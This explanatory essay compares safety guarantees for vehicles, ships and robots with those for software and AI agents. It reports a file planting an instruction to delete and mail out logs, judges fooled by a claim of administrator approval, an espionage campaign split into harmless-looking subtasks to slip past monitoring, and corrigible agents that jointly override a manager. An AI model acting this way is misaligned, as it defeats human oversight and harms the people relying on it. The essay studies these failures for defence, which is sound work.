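A car can also work out its response to each neighbor separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because neighbors only give it reasons to slow down. If cars also had to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, a car between two others could have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Similarly, an aircraft between two others can receive contradictory messages.

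### Who chooses the numbers?

Most criticism of RSS concerns the values in the formula. If the rear car can count on braking at only 2 m/s² because the road is slippery, the distance in the example rises from 56.5 to 117 meters. A distance suited to dry roads would be unsafe on ice, but Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a distance safe for an icy hill would make a car so cautious on dry, flat roads that few people would want to use it.

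The right values can be hard to know even on a particular road. Driving downhill lengthens the stopping distance, and a car in a tight turn has less grip left for braking. A car's brakes may also be wet, worn or overheated. The car in front may have better brakes or tires than the ones it came with, so how hard it can brake is uncertain too.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that assuming the front car can brake very hard would make driving extremely defensive, and that regulators should choose reasonable braking values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. But the car must then recognize which set of values applies. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories and proving safety within each. The only uncertainty left is then whether the car has identified the right category.

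*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a model that interprets images. Every two seconds, the model classifies the road surface, weather and light from the front camera's view. A program converts its answers into estimates of grip and visibility, which set the limits for a separate controller that adjusts the car 20 times a second. In simulation, the car completed every trial, in rain, fog, snow and darkness, and did better than a conventional controller. However, the proof now depends on the image model. If the model mistakes snow for a wet road, the car keeps a distance that would be safe on a wet road but is too short on snow.

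Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself can miss a collision, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose a car with good brakes (8 m/s²) follows a truck with poor ones (4 m/s²), both at 20 m/s, and the car keeps a steady speed during its driver's one-second response time. The car stops in 45 meters and the truck in 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the truck starts braking first, and the distance between them shrinks by 4 meters before the car has slowed to the truck's speed, so the car hits the truck if it starts any closer than that. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car may brake harder than the one behind. Koopman and colleagues give a longer formula that covers both cases.

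RSS can also be too strict. Its safe distances label many avoidable near-crashes unsafe, so *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test situations, doesn't use them alone to decide when a crash is unavoidable. A car that can no longer stop in time can sometimes still steer around the obstacle.

### Why must one ship hold its course?

At sea, the international collision regulations (COLREGS) give two ships different duties. When their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, usually by turning right and passing behind. The other ship must keep its course and speed (*stand on*). An overtaking ship must also keep clear of the one it overtakes. Both ships turn only when they meet head-on, each to its own right.

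The stand-on ship must hold its course because an unexpected turn could cancel out the other ship's maneuver, just as two aircraft gain nothing if both climb. Holding course makes the ship predictable, so the two captains don't need to exchange a message. But the stand-on ship may act once it becomes clear that the other isn't giving way, and it *must* act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. Similarly, under RSS, a car with right-of-way still has to avoid an accident if it safely can.

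The ship that gives way does all the maneuvering at first, so these rules are less vulnerable to an inattentive partner than the method in which each side does half. If the first ship fails to give way, the other has less time to avoid a collision but a clear duty to act.

COLREGS is less helpful when more than two ships meet. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship that is being overtaken by a second ship while a third crosses from its right. The first ship should hold its course for the ship overtaking it, but turn right for the one crossing. COLREGS puts avoiding a collision above obeying the other rules strictly, but doesn't specify which of the two duties the ship should break. This is becoming a practical problem for programmers because an international code adopted in 2026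 requires autonomous ships to obey COLREGS.

Lercher and colleagues start from a guideline in which regulators rank the legal concerns as far as they can and leave the rest unranked. A program turns this guideline into a set of priorities for each ship in a particular encounter. It then looks for a combination of courses in which no ship could better meet its own priorities if it alone changed course. Shipowners can add private goals, such as saving fuel, but these must rank below the legal ones.

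The researchers tested this on seven encounters with two to four ships, and some of the resulting courses broke a rule. For each violation, the program could show either that an equally or more important rule had forced it or that no available maneuver would have obeyed the rule. This would help an investigator tell an unavoidable violation from a careless one, though seven encounters are too few to show how well the method works in a crowded strait.

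### What if everyone is safe but nobody moves?

Suppose the two robots on the line want to swap places. They slow down as they approach each other and end up stuck about 1 unit apart forever. Both obey the certificate, so they don't collide, but they can't finish their tasks. This is a *deadlock*, in which every participant waits for another and none can proceed.

The robots might get stuck even on an open floor where they could drive around each other, because each makes the smallest change to its plan that keeps it safe. If a robot plans to drive straight at the other, the smallest change is to slow down without turning.

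Wang and colleagues let each robot detect this for itself. A robot that is standing still although its plan calls for movement is deadlocked, and what it does next depends on what is blocking it:

- If one neighbor is in the way, the robot tilts its plan to the left.
- If it is wedged between two neighbors, it relaxes its condition toward the left one and tightens the condition toward the right one.
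- If its neighbors leave it no safe movement at all, it waits.

The first two responses provably get the robot moving again without making it unsafe. All the robots veer the same way, so they circle clockwise around one another. Random nudges would be less reliable, because two robots might block each other again. Even the consistent rule doesn't guarantee that the robots reach their destinations. The certificate doesn't take those destinations into account, so the robots could keep moving without making progress, a problem known as *livelock*.

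Turning left doesn't help in a corridor with room for only one robot at a time. One robot has to wait in a side bay while the other passes, and identical programs can't determine which one waits, as with the self-driving cars that blocked each other. Fixed priorities would determine this only if both vehicles used the same ones. Of the other remedies, nudges may fail or even be unsafe, and messages can arrive late or mean different things to different systems.

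Qi and colleagues, who point out these weaknesses, propose that a vehicle should keep every acceptable outcome open for as long as possible. Each vehicle stores a number, its "opinion", for how strongly it leans toward one outcome, such as going first. It estimates the other vehicle's opinion from its movements and updates its own to fit. When neither outcome is clearly favored, the update rule magnifies small differences. If one vehicle edges forward slightly sooner, the other begins to lean toward waiting, which strengthens the first vehicle's leaning toward going.

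In three case studies, this method worked with every randomly chosen partner that was willing to accept one of the possible outcomes. It also worked between two identical vehicles. However, the theory covers only two vehicles at a time, and the method would fail against a partner determined to block the road.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, rule out deadlock from the start instead of detecting it. They point out that the emergency braking in Wang and colleagues' method may cause deadlocks. Their robots drive along corridors that cross, and two robots must never both be within stopping distance of the crossing. Faster robots have to keep farther away because they need more distance to stop.

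The designer gives each pair of robots two numbers, $q_{12}$ and $q_{21}$, which set how strongly each should yield to the other. The controller then balances three aims: staying safe, following each robot's own plan, and respecting these preferences. For two robots, the part of the cost that decides who yields is

$$u_m(q_{12}-q_{21})(u_1-u_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the robots' accelerations and $u_m$ is the hardest possible braking, a negative number. If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the cost is lowest when robot 1 accelerates more, so robot 1 tends to go first.

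The proof requires one robot to have the stronger claim against every other robot. It also requires every robot's own plan to make it accelerate whenever all the robots are standing still. If they were all stuck at the crossing, the favored robot's plan would make it accelerate, and the preferences could only increase that acceleration, so at least one robot always sets off.

A preference is more flexible than a fixed order. In one simulation, the favored robot broke down 10 meters from the center of the crossing, and the other went ahead. Under a fixed order, the second robot might have waited indefinitely. If the favored robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge.

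However, a central controller calculates every robot's acceleration in this method. The mathematics applies to any number of robots, but the simulations included only two. Somebody also has to choose the preferences, which is easy in one company's warehouse and harder when the vehicles have different owners.

### What do the proofs assume?

All of these guarantees require the vehicles to start from a safe position. The proofs also rely on most or all of the following assumptions:

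- **Known dynamics.** The designer has to know how each vehicle can move. In the RSS example, if the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 61.5 meters, so a gap of 56.5 is 5 meters too short.
- **Accurate sensing.** If the robots on the line overestimate the gap by 0.1, they may end up only 0.9 apart. A designer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the safe distance. But Koopman and colleagues note that with random sensor noise, there is always some small chance of a run of bad readings that leads to a crash.
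- **Timely action.** Each vehicle has to respond within the time that the proof allows. Doubling the response time in the RSS example to 2 seconds raises the minimum distance to 91 meters.
- **Compliance.** Each vehicle has to do its share. The half-each method needs this from both robots in every encounter, while the RSS following distance needs the car behind to respond properly and the car in front to brake no harder than expected.
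- **A safe fallback.** When no ordinary movement is safe, there has to be something else the vehicle can do. For a robot or a car this is usually stopping, which protects it only if the others can avoid a stationary vehicle. An airliner can't stop in midair, and a large ship may need a mile or more.

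## Which of these guarantees carry over to software agents?

A robot's certificate works because measurements of the robots' positions, speeds and braking ability describe everything relevant to a crash. Two database commands have no positions or speeds, so to prove something comparable about a software agent, an engineer has to find substitutes for the state, the safe region, the dynamics, the distance, the reaction time and the emergency stop.

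### What takes the place of distance?

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) supplies most of these substitutes. Its method is a filter between an agent and its tools that blocks some of the agent's tool calls.

The full state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. In their file-system test, the facts were whether the agent was in a protected directory, had permission to write, had obtained confirmation, and had already issued a destructive command. The unsafe states are those in which something irreversible and harmful has happened. The filter relies on logs of earlier runs for the dynamics, meaning how often each tool call led from one state to another.

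Distance becomes a probability. For each state, a computer works out the highest chance of harm in the remaining steps, whichever permitted actions the agent takes:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps left, $D(s)$ is the set of permitted actions, and $C(s,a)$ contains all the outcome probabilities consistent with the logs. The value is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. ACAS X also works backward in time, but it assumes the best action at each step, whereas the filter assumes the worst permitted one because nobody knows what the language model will do next. If the chance of harm at the start is above an agreed limit, a program forbids more actions until that chance falls below the limit.

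The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that *any* agent restricted to the permitted actions causes harm with at most the calculated probability. A company can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation, much as the Robotarium's certificate protects its robots from whatever code outsiders upload.

Baheri and Wei tested one filter with a scripted agent and six setups of small Qwen2.5 models, running each 150 times. In 39 of each agent's runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the company's logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of runs in which an agent did harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With the filter, no agent did harm in any of the 1,050 runs.

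The filter was built from logs that contained no harmful actions. It assumes that an action nobody has tried in a given state could have any outcome the engineer lists as possible, so it blocks the action if any of those outcomes is dangerous. A simpler filter that relied only on the outcomes in the logs certified the risk as zero and failed every time against an adversary.

Blocking also helped a 3-billion-parameter model complete more tasks. The model kept changing permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked these changes, the model went back and asked, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar benefit from small, exact checks on tool calls and database contents, which stopped silent errors that would have made a task unrecoverable.

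The proof holds only if the engineer chooses facts such that, once those facts and the next action are known, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei left out whether the agent had confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission, but they warn that passing such a test doesn't prove the choice of facts is good.

Other agents are a bigger obstacle. The proof assumes that the environment responds the same way whichever agent acts, as a file system does to a delete command. A second agent in the same file system might respond differently to a rival than to a colleague, or change its behavior after an update. The logged responses would then no longer match how the environment behaves. The certificate therefore covers one agent in stable surroundings, unlike the robots' certificates, which cover several agents moving at once.

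*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions inside the language model. It learns a safe region for the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it writes, and steers them toward that region. The method has no worst-case guarantee, because a finite set of examples can't cover every hidden state and a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

When a language model directs a physical machine, engineers can put an ordinary barrier filter between them, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. The guarantee comes from the machine's known physics, so it would hold even if the commands were random.

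### A budget can be divided exactly

Some rules for software agents are as precise as a minimum distance. Suppose that four agents may together spend 1,000 dollars on cloud computing. If agent $i$ has spent $s_i$, never exceeds its share $b_i$, and the shares add up to no more than 1,000, then

$$\sum_i s_i\le\sum_i b_i\le 1000.$$

If four agents each have an equal share of 250 dollars, none of them needs to know what the others are doing. Similarly, a service that accepts 100 requests a minute could let each agent send 25.

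Fixed shares leave some of the budget unused, just as they slow robots unnecessarily. If one agent needs 400 dollars and the others need 100 each, they need only 700 in total, but the first agent has to stop at 250. Another agent can give it 150 dollars, provided that the giver's share falls to 100 before the receiver's rises to 400.

Agents that check a common balance before spending can still overspend if the network fails. If two agents each hold a copy showing 50 dollars left, both can spend it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that this can't be avoided. Agents that have lost contact can safely keep spending only from amounts assigned to them beforehand.

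Even a correct division can fail when a reply gets lost. In an example from Zhu and Wang, agents A and B may each make one payment:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply never arrives.
3. A's controller assumes the payment failed and returns the unused amount to the common budget.
4. B receives that amount and makes another payment.
5. A's first payment goes through late.

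The agents have now made three payments with permission for two. A longer timeout wouldn't solve this, because the controller can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang's protocol either keeps the amount reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, or permanently writes that amount off. They prove that agents under this protocol never exceed the budget, despite crashes, repeated messages and network failures. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a trusted gateway, that the gateway can cap each charge, and that agents have no other way to pay.

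The cap on each charge corresponds to braking distance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a trial in which a monitor stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000. As Zhu and Wang point out, the monitor checks between actions, so one large call can exceed the limit before its token count is known. To stay within its budget, an agent whose calls can each use up to 16,000 tokens must not start another once it has used more than 24,000. The framework's rule for dividing budgets held in all 50 trials, but it covers only the tokens assigned, not the tokens used.

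In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), a program checks before any model runs that the agents' allowances fit within the total, such as time limits of 120, 60 and 30 seconds within a total of 300. The theorem guarantees only that the planned allowances fit, so a separate mechanism has to stop an agent that overruns.

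### Rules that need a judge

No such calculation can check whether an agent has followed the rule "Do not mislead the other party's customer." A hotel's agent might write, "Only two rooms are left at this price." This could be false, or it could be true but misleading because the hotel plans to release 50 more in an hour. Whether it breaks the rule depends on the facts, what the customer will take it to mean, and what the hotel's agent left out.

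*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) distinguishes these kinds of rule mathematically. A gate that checks each action before it happens can perfectly enforce a daily spending cap by keeping a running total for each recipient. It can also enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws access." But to enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address," it has to recognize personal data, which requires a judge that can be wrong.

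A judge's small error rate adds up over many messages. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent sends ten forbidden messages, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Making the judge stricter reduces misses but blocks more legitimate messages.

Ray measured this trade-off with 23 AI judges, which had to tell 97 legitimate instructions from 35 that served an attacker. When he tuned the judges to miss at most 5% of attacks, every one of them had to block everything. That result reflects the small sample more than the judges, since 17 or 18 attacks per tuning round are too few to support a 5% limit, even for a judge that catches them all. The results for a 10% limit are more informative. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, met that limit in the test but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

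The judges were also easy to fool. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Many of these judges were small, and they saw short instructions without context, so a frontier model that could read the whole conversation might do much better. But its reliability would still be measured by an error rate, whereas a spending cap can be proved to hold.

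A negotiated protocol could replace part of a vague rule with exact rules. For instance, it could require the hotel to attach its current room count to any claim about availability, and a program could compare the two. This would catch the false version of the message but not the misleading one.

### When is it safe to stop?

Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can always hand control to a person and stop without causing harm. This is reasonable if each tool call is complete in itself. But suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each from the old one as it goes. If a filter stops it after 600, neither database is complete, and a program that reads only one of them will miss some customers.

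Payments have a similar problem. Ray proves that if a gate can only allow or block actions, it can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also interfering with agents that obey it. Once a payment has gone out, the gate can't recall it or make the agent send the confirmation. The gate could block all payments, but that would also stop agents that obey the rule. A system can enforce the rule if it can hold a payment until the confirmation is ready and then release both.

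Engineers can often redesign a task so that stopping becomes safe. The migrating agent could copy all 1,000 records, check the copy, switch programs to the new database in one step, and delete the old records last. Anyone could then stop it before the switch and lose only time. If a task has an unavoidable point of no return, the agent should pass that point only when it already has the permissions and budget to finish. Wang and colleagues' stricter certificate similarly requires robots to leave enough room to stop before they need it.

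Undoing an action is less reliable. Zhu and Wang note that a refund for a duplicate purchase can fail or cost money, and they treat the refund as a new action that needs its own budget.

### Who should check the rules?

A filter run by an agent's owner protects other people only if they trust the owner. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested an alternative in a simulated town, using 79 runs with hypotheses and rules registered in advance. Ten agents, all built on xAI's Grok, could move, talk, work, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

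In some versions of the town, each action was an entry in a record, signed by the agent that made it. A *type*, a short signed document, defined which entries were valid, and the software rejected any invalid entry before it took effect. Validity depended on which tool an agent called, so the software could decide every case exactly. Under the strict type, it rejected all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. Towns where agents signed their actions but no type applied were no more stable than towns without signatures.

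A looser type allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of those runs, the agents reached the limit on intimidation and turned to punching, so a type has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried punishment in place of prevention. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the town sanctioned the offender if the report was proven. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses, and crimes fell from 154 to 118. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

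This is weak evidence that sanctions can't influence AI agents. Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict," and it treated reports as more conflict. It also stood to gain from intimidation. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, while a proven report made the offender lose 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points, and an agent that weighed these figures perfectly would also have continued.

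The last study divided the agents among three organizations and compared a central host with a shared record. One organization ran the central host. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports about the others' agents. With the shared record, an agent's action took effect only if both of the other organizations accepted the entry. The study ran each arrangement five times.

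| Arrangement | Crimes committed | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | – |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | – |
| Shared record, one organization cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host worked as well as the shared record. The difference under cheating follows directly from the rules, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, because the cheating organization never judged its own agents under the shared record. The agents' reactions were less predictable. None of their 42 complaints to the cheating host succeeded, yet they complained more on the second day than on the first, and nobody proposed expelling any of the cheating organization's agents.

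Requiring unanimous acceptance also gives each organization a veto, which it could use to block its rivals' legitimate actions. The cheating organization in the experiment didn't try this. The town also kept a shared engine that carried out the accepted actions, and the agents had no way to attack the engine or the protocol.

All the agents ran on one model family, one character committed most of the crimes, and each condition had only three to five runs. The researchers also designed the type system they were testing, and two of them designed the underlying protocol. They published their code and every run, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Their types have the same limit as Ray's exact rules. An agent could still mislead or insult another in a permitted message, and the study didn't count such harms.

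### Do safe agents make a safe group?

If every pair of robots stays far enough apart, the whole group avoids collisions, because a collision always involves two robots. Software harms often involve more than two agents. Suppose a service fails above 100 requests a minute and three agents send 40 each. Every pair passes a pairwise check because any two agents send only 80, but all three together send 120 and the service fails.

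Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anderson cites this as a case where safety did not carry over from individual agents to a group, since Anthropic's monitoring missed the attack when the hackers divided it.

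Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a similar result for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. They build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a harmful action.

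The person in this model sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent expects its action to be worth $\mu$, with uncertainty $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is, the agent is willing to wait when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same company. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With $\sigma=\beta=1$, an agent on its own will wait for the marketing manager, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

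If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the campaigns run alone. Suppose that agent 2 launches without asking. Agent 1's launch would then change the result by

$$z=0.4u_1+0.6u_2-u_2=0.4(u_1-u_2).$$

Agent 1 expects this to be worth $0.4\times0.96=0.384$. The variance of $z$ is $0.4^2\times2=0.32$, so the limit for waiting is now only 0.16, and agent 1 launches too. It does so because the manager might let the other campaign run alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 1. The only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to override the manager, although each would have waited on its own.

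The problem disappears if the manager always picks the best option, since waiting could then never be worse than acting. It also disappears if the values of the two campaigns add up. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together, because the other agents' contributions cancel out of each agent's comparison. But a small departure from additivity can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, and it stops waiting.

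The theorem applies to idealized agents that choose simultaneously and can't communicate, so it doesn't show how often language models would behave this way. These agents also share the same principal. Agents with different principals would have further reasons to act before anyone could stop them.

### When safety is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor.

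Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but at most 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the same team on another task.

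The researchers attribute much of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team concentrated on their own parts and were less likely to test the whole program on real patient data or fix problems they noticed elsewhere. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

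In that analysis, another Claude model labeled these behaviors from the transcripts. It had information on how well each program had done, which might have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat helped only some teams, and having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and the combination was the most dependable remedy in both programming tasks. The specification didn't lead to more testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer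 more cautious.

A program that treated everyone would catch every case but at great expense, so a higher score is not better in every way. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard for how a well-informed decision-maker would balance catching cases against limiting expense.

Traffic rules avoid diffusion of responsibility by assigning each duty to a particular participant. Under RSS, the car behind keeps a safe distance, and at sea, a ship gives way to another on its starboard side. The safety lead has a clear duty too, but it needs authority over everyone's files, which only a common owner can grant. Independently deployed agents would need a rule that assigns the duty based on the situation. In a shared codebase, for example, whichever agent merges last could be responsible for testing the combined program, but it would need to know the purpose of the earlier changes.

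## What happens when participants break the rules, lie or collude?

On July 1, 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. The units had correctly issued opposite instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. One crew followed TCAS, but the other followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite.

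A Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed at right angles, and both were at 36,000 feet. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar and his direct phone lines to neighboring centers, and a late flight into another airport kept drawing him to a second screen. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

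| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb." The crew start to descend | TCAS: "Descend." The crew start to descend | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | | The crew report their descent by radio | Is busy with the late flight and doesn't hear |
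| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | | |

Either plan alone would have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have crossed about 1,100 feet below it. Instead, both descended at nearly the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet.

A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the instructor in command answered, referring to the controller, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent, then steepened it after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller had no good way to discover the conflict, because his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground.

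### Why TCAS now overrides the controller

The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident, reports that both crews were following their training. The Boeing's airline taught its pilots to obey TCAS immediately. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited any maneuver opposite to a TCAS advisory. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their own judgment. The TCAS manufacturer called its system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority.

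The right-of-way rules didn't help either. Under the international rule, the Tupolev had priority and should have held its course. Under Russia's national rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft to the left at the same height was supposed to descend. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb. BFU does not list the Russian rule among the causes, but a crew could have found a rule to support holding course, descending or climbing.

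BFU argued that the TCAS advisory must always take priority over the controller's instructions. TCAS issues an advisory only when the controller's separation has failed, and by then the crew have no time to ask questions. They also have no better information than TCAS does. Above all, the other crew are relying on them, since each advisory is safe only if both crews follow their own.

The danger of a controller contradicting TCAS was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS advisory was to climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The 747's pilot avoided a collision with a sudden dive that seriously injured nine people. When the Überlingen collision happened, EUROCONTROL was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which urged crews to follow advisories and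 gave as its first example a controller's instruction that contradicted one. EUROCONTROL published the bulletin later that month.

ICAO strengthened its rules in 2003. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over.

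Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), version 7.0 would not do so while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. The restriction prevented frequent reversals, which would have made crews distrust the system. Because of this restriction, the Boeing's TCAS at Überlingen kept advising a descent while the other aircraft was also descending.

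Version 7.1 relaxes the restriction. EUROCONTROL had developed this change before the accident, and its simulations showed that the new software would have given the Boeing a climb instruction in time. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, researchers found eight other cases of the same flaw in Europe over five years, in which only chance prevented a collision. Version 7.1 did not appear until 2008, and the European Union gave operators of existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it.

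### When a protocol and a principal disagree

An AI agent can easily end up in the Tupolev crew's position. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to release a new version tonight, whatever happens. As it starts, another company's agent announces that it is moving the shared database and asks everyone to stop writing to it for ten minutes. The coding agent's instruction from its principal now contradicts the one from the protocol.

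The aviation rule suggests that the agent should wait. A ten-minute delay would do the developer little harm, whereas writing to the database could destroy data, and the other agent is relying on the pause. The agent should then tell the developer what happened and resume the release.

The same reasoning doesn't justify letting a protocol decide the whole dispute. TCAS takes priority for less than a minute in most encounters, and the FAA notes that following an advisory typically changes an aircraft's altitude by only 300 to 500 feet. TCAS never changes the aircraft's destination. The agents that settled their migration dispute with a tournament came closer to changing theirs, because two of them gave up what their users had asked for. A protocol should therefore be able to pause an agent for a limited time, but if the pause would defeat the task, the agent should ask its principal.

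Some exceptions are unavoidable, because stopping halfway through a task such as moving customer records can do harm. The European rule makes a similar exception for maneuvers that would endanger the aircraft. But an agent intent on finishing its task could misuse a broad exception, so the protocol would have to define the exception narrowly, for example by letting an agent complete only an operation it had declared beforehand.

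The rule also has to be the same everywhere. An agent may receive instructions from the company that trained its model, the business that deployed it, the user and the owner of the codebase. If one of them tells agents to put the user first and another tells them to put the protocol first, two agents may resolve the contradiction differently, as the two crews did.

### Participants that don't know the rules, or get them wrong

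A participant may fail to follow even clear rules because it never adopted the protocol, follows it incorrectly, gains by breaking it, or wants to cause harm. These problems need different remedies.

TCAS also protects against aircraft that carry only a transponder. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, a summary of the revision, the new software reverses an advisory if such an aircraft moves in the same vertical direction as the aircraft receiving it. AI agents will similarly have to share resources with older agents, ordinary scripts and people. They shouldn't assume that an unclaimed resource is free, since a developer may be editing a file without having claimed it. Most experiments have given every agent in a group the same instructions, so they offer little evidence about mixed groups.

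Mistakes remain common even among trained pilots. In Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there*, a study of radar data from nine million flight hours, crews followed only 38% of advisories and either ignored or moved opposite to 58%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Sources differ on how often crews moved in the opposite direction. The international controllers' federation IFATCA gives 34%, while FlightGlobal reports 22%. A later edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), also found aircraft flying daily with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic warnings.

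In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, a lower share than the radar study found. Part of the difference may come from slow responses, which pilots would remember as compliance but which would be counted as failures in the radar study. The most common reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. These crews trusted their own view of the situation more than the rule, even though they couldn't see which advisory TCAS had given the other crew.

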